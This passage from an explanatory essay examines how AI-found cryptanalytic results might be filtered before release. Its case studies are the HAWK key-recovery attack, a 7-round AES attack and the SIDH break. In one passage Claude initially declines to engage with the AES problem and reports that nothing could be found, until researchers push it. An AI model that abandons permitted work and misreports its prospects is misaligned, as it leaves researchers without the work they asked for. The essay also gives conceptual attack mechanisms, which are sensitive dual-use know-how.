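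The classifier should also give a reason for each flag. A tester who counted only flags would record a success even if the classifier flagged the LLL paper just because its title contains the word "Factoring". Rerunning the test without titles would expose some of these accidental successes.

Keeping later knowledge out is the hardest part. Any current language model's training data includes many accounts of LLL's use in codebreaking, and instructing the model to ignore them is not enough. Changing the names and notation may not work either, because the model can recognise the argument. A tester could train a new model only on text from before 1982, but there is much less of it, so the model would probably be poor at mathematics. If it failed to flag LLL, the tester could not tell whether the clues were absent in 1982 or the model was too weak to use them.

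Good historical cases are also scarce. Suppose a tester found 20. A classifier that flagged 5 per cent of papers at random would catch at least two of them about a quarter of the time, so two catches would be weak evidence that a classifier works. Four or more would be unlikely to be luck, since random flagging would catch that many less than 2 per cent of the time. But four catches out of 20 is a catch rate of only 20 per cent, far below the 90 per cent assumed earlier.

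The October manuscripts offer a way around the problem of later knowledge, because no model can have read about attacks that don't exist yet. A tester could score all the manuscripts now, publish a digital fingerprint of the scores so that any alteration could be detected, and compare the scores with any attacks that appear over the next ten or twenty years. The scores would have to stay secret until then, because a ranking of the papers most likely to break ciphers would also interest attackers. The result would be imprecise. If exactly three papers turned out to be hazardous and the classifier had flagged all three, its true catch rate could still be as low as 37 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence.

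## Checking results against named targets, with HAWK and AES

The other automatic filter, a consequence check, tries to use a new result to break a named target. No developer seems to have described using such a check to decide what a theorem prover may release, so the procedure below is a reconstruction, though its parts exist. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported two new attacks that an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found in the months before July. One attack recovers a working key in a few hours. The other needs more computation than anyone has, and two researchers took nearly a month to become confident that it was correct.

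### How a check would run

A developer could carry out a consequence check in six steps:

1. Write the target list, with the key size of each system and the cost of the best known attack.
2. Give a capable solver the new result, one target and a compute budget. The solver would probably be an AI model that can run programs and search the literature.
3. Ask for an attack that uses the result and costs less than the best known one.
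4. Run the proposed attack on scaled-down versions of the target, with keys small enough to recover.
5. Estimate the cost at real key sizes, from theory and from the small runs.
6. Compare the estimate with a threshold, and hold the result if the attack is cheaper than that.

A list from early July 2026 might have contained the following targets. The fourth column adds the attack complexities after Anthropic's results. The rows use different units, so the complexities are comparable only within a row.

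| Target | In use? | Best attack before | Best attack after | Can anyone run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | No, a practice target | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ | Yes |
| HAWK-512 | No, a proposed standard | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ | No |
| HAWK-1024 | No, a proposed standard | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² | No |
| AES-128 cut to 7 rounds | No, a research target | 2⁹⁹ | 2^89.3 to 2^91.4 | No |
| AES-128, all 10 rounds | Yes | About 2¹²⁶ | Unchanged | No |

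Researchers already do much of this for fixed targets. CryptanalysisBench, which Anthropic built with academic cryptographers, is a set of 191 codebreaking tasks. The Hacker News (2026) reports that five AI models each broke between 65 and 86 per cent of the schemes in the benchmark's easier tier, and between 6 and 12 full-strength schemes in the next tier. The benchmark measures the solver's skill, not a new theorem's usefulness for attacks, because the tasks don't include a new theorem to exploit.

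The workflow closest to a routine check is the one the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik describes in *AI grinding*. An AI model proposes many attacks on a published scheme, and he and a colleague test them and discard most. In August he examined a newly published scheme for computing on encrypted data and found a serious flaw the same day. Under some settings the scheme allowed, the random noise hiding the secret disappeared, and anyone could usually compute the private key from the public one. A consequence check is harder than Olejnik's search for attacks on a given scheme, because it starts with a theorem and the solver must try each target in turn to work out which schemes the theorem harms.

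### The hidden symmetry in HAWK

HAWK is a signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Its signatures are only 555 bytes long, and computers can produce and check them quickly using whole-number arithmetic. In May 2026 it became the only lattice scheme among the nine candidates in the third round of NIST's search for additional signature standards.

The lattice behind HAWK is the simplest one, the set of all points with whole-number coordinates. The secret key is a set of vectors that generates this lattice. The public key gives the lengths of those vectors and the angles between them, but not their coordinates. To forge signatures, an attacker has to find whole-number vectors with the same lengths and angles. This is a case of the lattice isomorphism problem, which is to match two descriptions of the same lattice.

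A symmetry of a lattice is a movement that maps the lattice onto itself. For example, reflecting a square grid in its diagonal leaves the grid unchanged. Only the points on the diagonal stay in place, and they form a one-dimensional set inside the two-dimensional grid. An attacker who knows a suitable symmetry of a large lattice can limit the search to the points it leaves in place, which have half as many dimensions. HAWK's construction gives its lattice some symmetries that were already known, but those don't help an attacker. In 2025 Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, one of HAWK's designers, proved that any further symmetry would lead to the key through a lattice of half the dimension. They said that this did not affect HAWK at the time, because nobody knew how to find such a symmetry.

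Mythos found a way to obtain the extra symmetry that van Gent and Pulles's method requires. HAWK packs its coordinates into expressions such as 3 + 2ζ + ζ², where ζ is a fixed complex number. Replacing ζ with −ζ turns this into 3 − 2ζ + ζ², and the replacement preserves addition and multiplication. Applying it throughout the secret key produces a second key, and some matrix converts the first key into the second. The attacker knows neither key, but can use the public key to write down equations that the matrix must satisfy. The whole-number solutions form a lattice with half as many dimensions as the original, and the matrix is one of its shortest vectors. Once lattice reduction has found the matrix, the attacker has the extra symmetry.

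Anthropic researchers Straznickas and Weis prove in *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* that the hardest step in recovering a HAWK-512 key is now a search in 257 dimensions. The best earlier attack worked in blocks of 452 dimensions. In *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), Markku-Juhani Saarinen notes that HAWK's designers already knew most of the ingredients of the attack. Saarinen is a cryptographer at Tampere University who had been testing another attack on HAWK that summer.

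If this had been a consequence check, van Gent and Pulles's theorem would have been the new result and HAWK the target. The search took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000 at Anthropic's customer prices. The person supervising it was not an expert in lattice cryptography and mostly gave project management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

A person can confirm the attack on HAWK-256, the practice size that HAWK's designers published for codebreakers, without understanding the mathematics. Anthropic released a program that takes a public key and finds a signing key that differs from the original but does the same job. According to The Hacker News, this should take about 3 hours and 42 minutes on a server with 96 processor cores. The program then signs a message with the key it found, and NIST's reference software accepts the signature.

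Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June and published it on 28 July. The designers confirmed it and withdrew HAWK from the NIST process the next day. Doubling the key parameters would have restored HAWK's security but made it too bulky to compete. Léo Ducas, one of the designers, told Leiden University (2026) that HAWK had succeeded in getting people to test a new idea seriously. Nobody had to replace any software, which supports Matthew Green's argument that flaws do less harm if researchers find them while new ciphers are still being chosen.

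### From small keys to real ones

Nobody can run the attack on HAWK-512 or HAWK-1024, so a filter would have to rely on estimates for them. A common estimate for finding a shortest vector in d dimensions is about 2^(0.292d) steps. The attack on HAWK-256 needs a search in 129 dimensions, which gives the reported 2³⁸. For the two larger sizes, Straznickas and Weis count logic gates and include the many times the search has to be repeated. A single search for HAWK-256 takes 2⁵² gates, so the 2³⁸ in the table makes HAWK-256 look easier to break, relative to the larger sizes, than it is.

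Whether the filter holds the result depends on its threshold. NIST wants the smallest keys in its new standards to be at least as hard to break as AES-128, which it estimates would take 2¹⁴³ gates. Its estimate for the highest security level is 2²⁷² gates. HAWK-512 and HAWK-1024 met these levels before July but fell well short afterwards. A filter that protects claimed security levels would therefore have held the result, but one that stops only feasible attacks would have released it if the target list left out the practice size.

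The estimates are also open to dispute. The figure of 2¹⁰⁸ for HAWK-512 is an upper limit that follows from a proof about how many searches the attack needs. Straznickas and Weis also give a less cautious estimate of about 2^80.8, based on how lattice reduction usually behaves, which is smaller by a factor of roughly 150 million. With a threshold of 2¹⁰⁰, the filter would release the result if it used the first estimate and hold it if it used the second.

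Small runs can't settle the question by themselves. On a single processor core, Anthropic's program recovered keys in 0.7 seconds at size 16, 1.4 seconds at size 32, 19 seconds at size 64 and 8.6 minutes at size 128. The last doubling multiplied the time by about 27. If the next did the same, HAWK-256 would take about 4 hours on one core. The 96-core server needs the equivalent of about 355 hours on one core, roughly 90 times as much. The comparison is rough, because the program uses an additional search method at the larger size. But the error is typical of attacks whose running time grows exponentially, because each doubling of the size multiplies the time by more than the previous doubling did. An extrapolation has to start from a theory of how the running time grows, which the small runs can then test.

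### Seven rounds of AES

AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds. Researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to measure the full cipher's safety margin. The best attack on seven rounds dated from 2013 and took about 2⁹⁹ steps. It also required the attacker to choose 2¹⁰⁵ messages (about 4 × 10³¹) and obtain their encryptions under the same unknown key. That is too many to collect in practice, so the attack was useful only for measuring the cipher's strength.

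The attacker first builds an enormous table of the patterns that the middle rounds can produce. They then guess parts of the key, use the guesses to undo the outer rounds, and check whether the resulting pattern is in the table. One of these parts is a byte, and the 2013 attack tried all 256 of its possible values.

Mythos found a way to do the lookup without knowing that byte, which it called the Möbius Bridge. Suppose the table contains the list 3, 7, 12, and an unknown key multiplies every number by 2 and adds 5. The attacker then sees 11, 19, 29. The gaps have changed from 4 and 5 to 8 and 10, but their ratio is still 4 to 5. If the table stores the ratios of the gaps instead of the numbers, the attacker can find the right entry without guessing the key. AES uses a different arithmetic, with only 256 numbers, but one of its components is built so that the unknown byte has much the same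 effect as the key in this example.

The first version of the attack needed 256 times fewer guesses, but the new calculation was so slow that the whole attack would have taken 2^99.7 steps, slightly more than the 2013 attack. Mythos then found several shortcuts that reduced the total to between 2^89.3 and 2^91.4 steps, depending on the counting method. This is the reported speed-up of 200 to 800 times. A solver that had run out of budget after the first version would have reported no improvement.

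An attack of 2⁸⁹ steps is too long to run, so two other Anthropic researchers, Nasr and Carlini, tested its parts in *Cryptanalysis of 7-Round AES via the Algebraic Structure of its S-box*. They also ran the complete attack on a miniature AES with a 24-bit key and recovered all eight keys they tried. At that size, trying every key takes far less work than building the table, so the test showed that the parts fit together but not that the attack saves time.

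They next tested the attack on real seven-round AES. Their program used the key to find the right pair of messages and build the one table entry it needed, because neither step was feasible without the key. It then recovered the key in all 50 trials. They also timed the main components of the old and new attacks on the same computer. The timings implied that the new attack was about 360 times as fast as the 2013 attack as published, or about 115 times as fast if the old attack also used the new shortcuts.

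A Lean proof addressed another concern, that wrong guesses might match table entries too often, but it applies only to the complete fingerprint and assumes that wrong guesses produce random values. The attack stores only the first 13 bytes of the fingerprint. Nasr and Carlini acknowledge that they could not prove the property they needed, so they relied on measurements.

Mythos needed tens of hours to find the central idea, and Nasr and Carlini spent hundreds of hours checking the work. They are not specialists in this kind of cryptography, so experts might have been quicker. Six cryptographers commented on a draft, including Adi Shamir, who broke the Merkle–Hellman cipher in 1982.

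The two cases differ mainly in whether the attack can be run to completion. Mythos also attacked 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices. The best earlier attack needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages. The new one needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and takes under an hour on a desktop computer. Like the AES attack, it does not break the full cipher, but Anthropic was much more confident in it because anyone can pick a random key and check whether the program finds it.

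A filter may therefore take the longest to assess the least dangerous attacks. If the target list contained only the full AES, the check would have released the Möbius Bridge at once, because the best attack on the full cipher is still only about four times faster than trying every key. If the list also contained reduced versions as an early warning, the filter would have held this harmless result for about a month while people checked it.

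### A false alarm and an open question

A solver can also propose an attack that doesn't work. *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey and colleagues, June 2026) described an algorithm that would break HAWK in polynomial time, meaning that its running time would grow only as a power of the key size. That would have been far worse for HAWK than Anthropic's attack. But the algorithm depended on four unproved assumptions, and the researchers said they weren't claiming a break because they hadn't tested them.

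Saarinen tested them with the help of two AI models, over about 48 hours and perhaps a few hundred prompts. The algorithm tries repeatedly until it succeeds. At size 8 it succeeded in 17 of 2,467 attempts, and at size 16 in none of 51. The size 16 result is only weak evidence that the success rate falls, because an unchanged rate would still produce no successes in 51 attempts about 70 per cent of the time.

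A different measurement gave stronger evidence against the claim. Each attempt produces an algebraic object that belongs to one of many classes, and only one class leads to the key. When the size doubled, the typical number of classes rose from 242 to 87,330, a factor of about 360, whereas the claim implied that the number of attempts should grow roughly eightfold. Saarinen traced the problem to one of the four assumptions, and members of the team later accepted that it was invalid. His small experiment dispelled a false alarm within days, but only because he looked at why attempts were failing as well as how often.

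McEliece is a code-based cipher that became part of an international standard in 2026. In a recent paper, Ashrujit Ghoshal, Yuval Ishai and others describe a new way to tell its public keys from random data and sketch how this might lead to decryption. They could not test the whole method on the kind of code that McEliece uses. As of mid-August, Saarinen had found no convincing evidence that it works against the standard version, and no clear evidence that it doesn't. A consequence check therefore needs a third verdict, "unresolved", besides "attack found" and "no attack found". Holding every unresolved result would stop a good deal of theoretical work, perhaps for years, but releasing them all might release a real attack that nobody has yet completed.

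### What a failed search leaves open

A check that finds a working attack confirms the hazard, but a check that finds nothing doesn't rule out an attack, because the solver may have missed it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a theorem has a 10 per cent chance of leading to an attack, and that the solver finds an attack 30 per cent of the time if one exists. After one failed search, the chance that an attack exists falls only to about 7 per cent. Ten failures would reduce it to 0.3 per cent if the searches were independent.

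Searches by the same model are unlikely to be independent, as the AES work showed. At first Claude would not engage with the problem and reported that it had found nothing because there was nothing easy to find in the most-studied cipher of its kind. After a researcher told it that models tend not to try because they think the task is impossible, Claude reorganised the search around new ideas. Over the following days the researcher had to intervene three more times, once because Claude was still trying simple attacks and once because it wanted to switch to a different cipher. Repeating the first search ten times would probably have led to the same confident conclusion each time, that AES was too hard.

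The AI agents also nearly missed the HAWK attack. Two of them investigated its central idea. One rejected it as infeasible, but the other kept going and found out how to use it. A check that used only the agent that rejected the idea would have cleared van Gent and Pulles's theorem as harmless to HAWK.

A developer can estimate how often its solver misses attacks by testing it on schemes known to be breakable. In CryptanalysisBench, even the best model left 14 per cent of the easier schemes unbroken. Such tests probably underestimate the miss rate, because the solver's training data may include published attacks on the same schemes.

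The gap widens if the checker is weaker than the prover. A developer might use its strongest model to prove theorems and a cheaper one to check them, because there are so many to check. OpenAI spent about $200 on computation for each of its ten results in August. A search like the one on HAWK costs about 500 times as much and covers one target. Running it on all 722 of OpenAI's October manuscripts, against seven kinds of cipher, would cost about $500 million. Using a relevance classifier to narrow the set to 39 papers first would reduce the cost to about $27 million, but any hazards that the classifier missed would go unchecked. Developers therefore have a strong incentive to use a cheaper solver, which may be unable to follow up ideas that the prover could have developed.

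Even a search that finds an attack may underestimate the danger, because somebody else may find a better one. On 30 July, two researchers in Bordeaux submitted another attack on HAWK to the main archive for cryptography papers. Their paper, *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk* (Mureau and Pellet-Mary, 2026), reduces the problem to searches in 385 dimensions for HAWK-512, compared with 257 in Anthropic's attack. By the rule given earlier, each of their searches would take about 2³⁷ times as much computation. A check that had found only their attack would have correctly shown that HAWK was weaker than its designers thought, but it would have greatly overestimated the work needed to break it.

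A check that finds no hazard can also go out of date. Van Gent and Pulles's theorem was public for months before anyone used it against HAWK. A developer would have to repeat its checks whenever a much stronger model appeared. By then the results that had passed would already be public, so the developer could only warn about any new hazard it found, not withhold the results.

### A filter that produces attacks

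A consequence check is codebreaking research. If it succeeds, the developer has a working attack, an estimate of the computation it requires and a transcript that explains how to find it. These are more dangerous than the theorem that prompted the check. Before Anthropic's search, someone who wanted to attack HAWK had a theorem about symmetries but no symmetry to apply it to. Sixty hours later, there was a program that could compute a private key from a public key.

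Anthropic could publish this program because nobody was using HAWK. The program accepts only HAWK-256 keys, but this gives limited protection because the accompanying paper explains the attack for all sizes. A developer also could not make the check safe by listing only weakened versions as targets. An attack on a cipher with fewer rounds may fail on the full cipher, but an attack that uses the structure of a lattice usually works at every size and just takes longer at larger ones.

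If the target were in use, the developer would need to keep the transcripts and code on isolated machines, limit how many people have access, and decide in advance whom to tell. Anthropic took some similar steps before it published in July. It informed HAWK's designers in June and shared advance copies with the US government and industry partners. But CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* reports that the company had not settled how people should respond if a model found a flaw in a cipher that protects critical infrastructure.

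A ban on codebreaking research would also prevent this check. OpenAI's reported restrictions in November would have stopped most of its staff from asking a model for an attack that needs less computation, which is the third step of the procedure. Only the small group with a "need to know" could have run the check. The safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in December could similarly limit everyone else. A university checking its own theorem before publication might find that the best commercial models refused to help.

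Saarinen objects to this concentration of ability. He compares the politics of closed American models with the US government's efforts in the 1990s to control the spread of cryptography, and he wants powerful open models for mathematics and cryptography. Such models would let outsiders repeat a developer's checks and try targets the developer left off its list. They would also let an attacker run the same search on any published theorem, with no obligation to report the results. A developer that relies on consequence checks therefore has reason to run them before publication, even if open models are weaker than its own, because anyone who can pay for the computation can run them afterwards.

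## A 1997 theorem on curves and the 2022 break of SIDH

The theorem that led to the HAWK attack had been public for months before a model used it. Ernst Kani's theorem on curves had been in print for 25 years when two cryptographers in Belgium used it in July 2022 to break SIDH, a method for agreeing on a secret key. SIDH dates from 2011, so it did not exist when Kani published the theorem.

### Kani's paper in 1997

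An elliptic curve has an equation of the form y² = f(x), where f is a cubic polynomial. If f has degree five or six, the curve usually has genus two. Some genus-two curves have a map onto an elliptic curve, and Kani counted such curves in *The number of curves of genus two with elliptic differentials* (1997).

Codebreakers later used Kani's criterion about surfaces. Two points on an elliptic curve can be added, but on a genus-two curve only pairs of points can be added, and these pairs form a surface called the curve's Jacobian. Two elliptic curves also form a surface, in which each point consists of one point from each curve. There are isogenies between these surfaces too. An isogeny that starts from two elliptic curves usually leads to a Jacobian, and Kani worked out when it leads to two elliptic curves instead.

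A blocklist in 1997 would have missed Kani's paper or caught it by accident. The word "isogeny" is not in the title or the catalogue keywords, which concern elliptic differentials and genus-two curves. A filter for isogenies would have had to search the full text, and it would then have stopped much of the research on elliptic curves, including fast ways to count a curve's points, which designers need when they choose safe curves for ciphers. Neal Koblitz had proposed ciphers based on curves of higher genus in 1989, so a cautious maintainer might have added those curves to the blocklist and stopped the paper for a reason unrelated to SIDH.

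A consequence check would have tested the criterion against RSA, elliptic-curve ciphers and perhaps Koblitz's proposal. It would almost certainly have cleared the criterion, which would have been the correct result for those targets. Jean-Marc Couveignes devised an isogeny-based key exchange in 1997, but he didn't publish it until 2006, and Kani's theorem doesn't threaten it anyway.

### Secret walks between curves

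David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed supersingular isogeny Diffie–Hellman (SIDH) in 2011. It was meant to let two people agree on a secret even if an eavesdropper reads everything they send. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* describes it as a pair of secret walks through a huge network whose points are elliptic curves and whose links are isogenies. Even a fairly short walk ends at a curve that looks random.

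A toy example shows what Alice and Bob send. The arithmetic uses a prime that is one less than a power of 2 times a power of 3, here 863 = 2⁵ × 3³ − 1. The degree of an isogeny is the number of points it sends to zero. Alice takes five steps of degree 2, so her whole walk is an isogeny of degree 32. Bob takes three steps of degree 3, so his walk has degree 27.

The starting curve is public, and so are two points on it, P and Q, of order 27, meaning that it takes 27 copies of either one to add up to zero. Bob picks a secret number m from 0 to 26. His isogeny is the one that sends P + mQ and its multiples to zero. Alice picks hers in the same way, using two other public points of order 32.

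Each of them publishes the curve where their walk ends. Bob has to repeat his walk from Alice's curve, but P and Q are not on it, so Alice also publishes P′ and Q′, the images of P and Q under her isogeny. Isogenies preserve addition, so P′ + mQ′ is the image of P + mQ, and Bob can use it to find the matching walk from her curve. He publishes the images of Alice's two points for the same reason. Both arrive at the same curve, apart from a change of coordinates, and use it as their shared secret.

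SIKE, a version of SIDH that allows long-term public keys, entered NIST's competition for quantum-resistant ciphers in 2017. It was slower than many of its rivals but the most compact. With compression, an SIDH public key could be as short as 336 bytes. On 5 July 2022 NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round.

Kani's paper had been in print for 14 years when SIDH appeared, so no filter on new results could have withheld it by then. A consequence check would also have passed Jao and De Feo's paper introducing SIDH, because that paper broke no existing cipher. To find the weakness, someone would have had to check the new cipher against old theorems.

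Adding "isogenies" to a blocklist after 2011 would mainly have stopped the people who were testing SIDH. In 2017 Christophe Petit showed that the extra points weaken some variants of it. His attack needed one party's degree to be larger than the square of the other's. In SIKEp434, the smallest version of SIKE, the degrees are nearly equal, at 2²¹⁶ and 3¹³⁷ (about 2²¹⁷). The attack therefore didn't affect SIKE, and a consequence check would have correctly shown that. In 2021 Craig Costello, a member of the SIKE team, suggested replacing SIKE's special starting curve with a random one as a precaution, in case such attacks ever worked against it.

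### From published points to a test

Thomas Decru had been trying to use the ideas behind SIDH to improve another kind of cryptography. That failed, but it made him suspect his approach could work as an attack. He and Wouter Castryck, his colleague at KU Leuven, searched the literature and came across Kani's paper. Castryck told Quanta Magazine that working out the attack then took "one or two days". *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, posted on 30 July 2022) describes how to recover Bob's walk a little at a time by testing guesses.

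In the toy example, Bob has published the images of two points of order 32. Because isogenies preserve addition, Eve can work out from these where his isogeny sends every point of order 32. She guesses the first two of his three steps, which have nine possibilities. If a guess is right, a single step of degree 3 connects the curve she has reached to Bob's public curve.

To test the guess, she needs a helper isogeny whose degree brings the total up to a power of 2. Degree 5 works, because 3 + 5 = 8. Kani's theorem combines the helper and the unknown step into one isogeny that starts from a pair of elliptic curves. The degrees add much as squares do in a product of ordinary matrices. Multiplying the matrix with rows (x, −y) and (y, x) by its transpose gives x² + y² times the identity matrix. In Kani's setting, isogenies replace x and y, and their degrees replace x² and y². Since the degrees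 add up to 8 = 2³, Eve can compute the combined isogeny in three steps.

She can do this without knowing Bob's last step. To compute the combined isogeny, she needs only the points it sends to zero. Those depend on the helper, which she chose, and on where the unknown step sends points of order 8, which she can work out from the images Bob published. The first of the three steps goes from the pair of elliptic curves to a Jacobian, and the second goes to another Jacobian. If her guess was right, Kani's theorem guarantees that the third leads back to a pair of elliptic curves. If it was wrong, the third almost certainly leads to one more Jacobian. Eve can tell which happened by checking whether one determinant is zero.

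The helper is easy to find because SIKE's starting curve has an extra map to itself, which provides helpers of any degree of the form u² + 4v², such as 5 = 1² + 4 × 1². If the difference doesn't have this form, Eve can guess a different number of steps or use a smaller power of 2.

At full size, in SIKEp434, Bob takes 137 steps, so he has about 2²¹⁷ possible walks. Eve guesses the first few steps together and then has three options for each later step, so she needs only a few hundred tests.

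### Running times and the filters of 2022

Two days after the attack paper appeared, Sutherland (2022) gave an overview in *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*, including the attack's running times on a single processor core. The number in each version's name is the length of its prime p in bits. Microsoft had offered $50,000 for breaking the smallest, a practice version. The third column is derived from an estimate in the slides for a later talk, *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH* (Castryck and Decru, 2023), that the best general attack until then took about the fourth root of p operations.

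| Version | NIST security level | Steps in the best earlier attack | Time for the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| $IKEp217 | None, a practice target | 2⁵⁴ | Under 5 minutes |
| SIKEp434 | 1 | 2¹⁰⁸ | About 1 hour |
| SIKEp503 | 2 | 2¹²⁶ | About 2 hours |
| SIKEp610 | 3 | 2¹⁵² | About 8 hours |
| SIKEp751 | 5 | 2¹⁸⁸ | About 20 hours |

Doubling the prime from 217 to 434 bits multiplied the work of the earlier attack by about 2⁵⁴ but the time of the new one by only about 12, so longer keys could not have made SIKE secure. Castryck and Decru later cut the new attack's time on SIKEp434 to about ten minutes, still on one core.

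If a prover had produced this attack in July 2022, every filter would have caught it. The paper is openly about isogenies and codebreaking, and a consequence check could have run the program and recovered a key within the hour. The benefit of withholding the result is less clear. SIKE was still a candidate, and NIST had promoted it only 25 days earlier. Google and Cloudflare had tried it on some web traffic in 2019, but always together with an elliptic-curve cipher, so breaking SIKE alone would not have exposed those messages. Delay would mostly have given people more time to adopt a broken cipher. Jao, one of SIKE's inventors, told Quanta Magazine he was disappointed, but "at least it got broken now".

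### Two more attacks within two weeks

Luciano Maino and Chloe Martindale posted a second attack on 8 August. They had found it mostly independently, although Maino had worked with Castryck and Decru on a related project. A later version, *A Direct Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*, merges this work with a paper by Benjamin Wesolowski and removes most of the guessing. The secret isogeny is an entry in the combined isogeny's matrix, so Eve can evaluate the combined isogeny at suitable points and read off Bob's or Alice's secret directly. In favourable cases she needs to compute only one isogeny between surfaces, instead of one or more for every step of the walk.

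Their attack also works on a random starting curve, but more slowly. Without the extra map, Eve can build the helper only if its degree is a product of small primes. The degree is the difference between a large power of 2 and a large power of 3, which rarely has this form, so she has to adjust the numbers by guessing a few steps until it does. The running time grows faster than any fixed power of the key length but more slowly than an exponential.

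Three days later, Damien Robert closed this gap in *Breaking SIDH in Polynomial Time*. He uses four copies of each curve, which together form an eight-dimensional object. On four copies of any curve, Eve can build a helper from four whole numbers, and its degree is the sum of their squares. Every positive whole number is a sum of four squares, so a helper always exists. For instance, if the degrees were 16 and 9, their difference would be 7, which does not have the form u² + 4v² but does equal 2² + 1² + 1² + 1².

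Robert's proof covers every starting curve, so Costello's precaution would not have protected SIKE. For keys like SIKE's, the attack's running time grows at about the same rate as the key exchange's, though with a larger constant. SIKE's designers now state on their website, *Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation*, that SIKE and SIDH "are insecure and should not be used".

### What the attacks left standing

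None of the three attacks shows that finding isogenies is easy in general. According to Robert, the best known methods still take exponential time, even on a quantum computer, when given only two suitable elliptic curves and no images of points. Maino and colleagues list CSIDH, CSI-FiSh and the signature scheme SQIsign among the systems their attack doesn't affect, because none of them publishes the images of points under a secret isogeny. The attack does apply to B-SIDH and Séta, which publish such images.

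A developer who wanted to protect isogeny ciphers might have put the general problem of finding an isogeny between two given curves on the target list. A consequence check would then have passed Castryck and Decru's attack, which doesn't solve that problem. The check would have flagged the attack only if the list contained SIDH or SIKE as specified, including every number that the two parties send.

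Designers have tried to repair SIDH by disguising the points. In M-SIDH, each party multiplies both images by the same secret number before publishing them. *A Polynomial Time Attack on Instances of M-SIDH and FESTA* explains that this requires a prime of close to 6,000 bits for ordinary security, which makes the exchange much slower. Another scheme, FESTA, can multiply the two images by different secret numbers. The paper also presents a fast attack on some versions of both schemes. An automatic check would have to treat each repair as a new target.

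### The attack's mathematics in signature schemes

*Breaking SIKE* (2023), a set of lecture slides, names a new way of writing down isogenies as the attack's most important by-product. Previously, people usually described an isogeny of large degree as a chain of small steps, which is possible only if the degree is a product of small primes. With Robert's method, the degree and the images of two well-chosen points are enough. The order of the points must be a product of small primes and exceed twice the square root of the degree. In the toy example, the degree is 27, and twice its square root is about 10.4. Bob's images of points of order 32 therefore already described his secret isogeny completely, although in 2011 nobody knew how to recover the isogeny from them.

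SQIsign, which dates from 2020, benefited most. The signer uses secret knowledge about a curve to produce an isogeny that nobody else could find, and the verifier checks it. The original scheme had short signatures, but signing was slow, partly because the isogeny had to be a chain of small steps. In 2023 Pierrick Dartois, Antonin Leroux, Robert and Wesolowski designed SQIsignHD, in which the signer can use an isogeny of almost any degree and describe it by the images of points. The verifier reconstructs it in higher dimensions, as an attacker on SIDH would. This is safe because the signer intends to reveal the isogeny in the signature, and the secret behind the public key stays hidden.

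Later versions need only two dimensions, which makes checking a signature faster. The version that SQIsign's designers submitted to NIST in 2025 has 148-byte signatures at the lowest security level, about a quarter of the size of HAWK's. Robert and Wesolowski, who both helped break SIDH, were among the first to build something from the same mathematics. A filter that kept the attack secret or a blocklist that covered isogenies would have delayed these schemes.

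### Testing new ciphers against old theorems

A developer could respond to cases like this by rechecking old results whenever somebody publishes a new cipher, but checking the theorems one at a time would be far too expensive. If the mathematical literature contains four million papers, which is only a rough guess, running a search like the $100,000 one that broke HAWK for each paper would cost $400 billion per new cipher.

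Starting from the cipher is much cheaper. One solver receives the full specification and access to the literature, and looks for anything that might help break it, as Castryck and Decru did. NIST accepted 69 designs into the first round of its competition in 2017, and one search for each would have cost about $7 million at the same price. Searching once a year for a break of SIDH from 2011 to 2021 would have cost $1.1 million. There is usually time for this, since new ciphers have historically taken 10 to 20 years to come into general use, according to a NIST estimate that AI Frontiers cites.

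It is less certain that such a search would have found the attack, because capable people had looked and failed. Martindale and Panny (2019), in *How to not break SIDH*, described several unsuccessful ways to exploit the published points. One was to extend Petit's method to degrees of similar size, as in SIKE. Robert later observed that his own attack can be seen as Petit's method in higher dimensions, so Martindale and Panny were close to an idea that would have worked. Early in 2022, Kutas (2022), in *Torsion point attacks on SIDH like cryptosystems*, still called isogeny-based cryptography a promising approach. Kristin Lauter, who helped found the field and had worked on the surfaces in Kani's theorem, told Quanta Magazine "shame on me" for not thinking of the attack.

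On the other hand, Castryck and Decru needed at most two days to devise the attack once they had the right theorem. The hard part was connecting two subjects, and an AI model that has read widely in both may be better at that than most specialists. Claude Mythos Preview did something similar with HAWK when it found the symmetry that an existing theorem required. As with LLL, this can't be tested fairly on a current model, because the model has almost certainly read about the attack.

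Somebody would also have to repeat the search as models improve. NIST and the designers of a cipher are better placed to do this than the developer of a theorem prover, since they know when a new cipher appears and can still change or withdraw it. They can publish any attack they find before the cipher is in use. If they find one afterwards, they face the same problem of secrecy as a developer whose consequence check succeeds, except that the theorem behind the attack is already public.

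Some attacks also need more than one old result. Robert combined Kani's idea with a construction on four copies of a surface or curve, which Yuri Zarhin had used in 1974 for an unrelated purpose. A list of 1,000 relevant papers contains about 500,000 pairs, and checking them all at $100,000 a pair would cost about $50 billion. A solver therefore has to choose which combinations to pursue and may choose the wrong ones.

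## Expert review of four lattice papers in 2026

HAWK and SIKE were only candidates when researchers broke them, so few people had software to replace. ML-KEM was already in wide use by October 2025, when most of the human web traffic through the network company Cloudflare had post-quantum encryption, according to the company's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). A year later, unreleased Claude models found a faster quantum method for some of the problems behind ML-KEM and the signature standard ML-DSA. Anthropic sent drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government, then published four papers on 30 November 2026. The experts reached a clear verdict within two weeks, but by then many people feared something much worse than what the papers contained.

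### From private drafts to a leaked title

Anthropic showed its results to several cryptographers on 16 November, according to IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie*. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that more specialists learned of the finding after a lattice workshop at MIT that month. On 25 November, Scott Aaronson wrote that he was virtually certain the AI companies were sitting on cryptographic bombshells. thezvi attributes much of the early panic to a misreading of Aaronson. On 27 November, Aaronson added that a coming theoretical breakthrough would not endanger any system in use.

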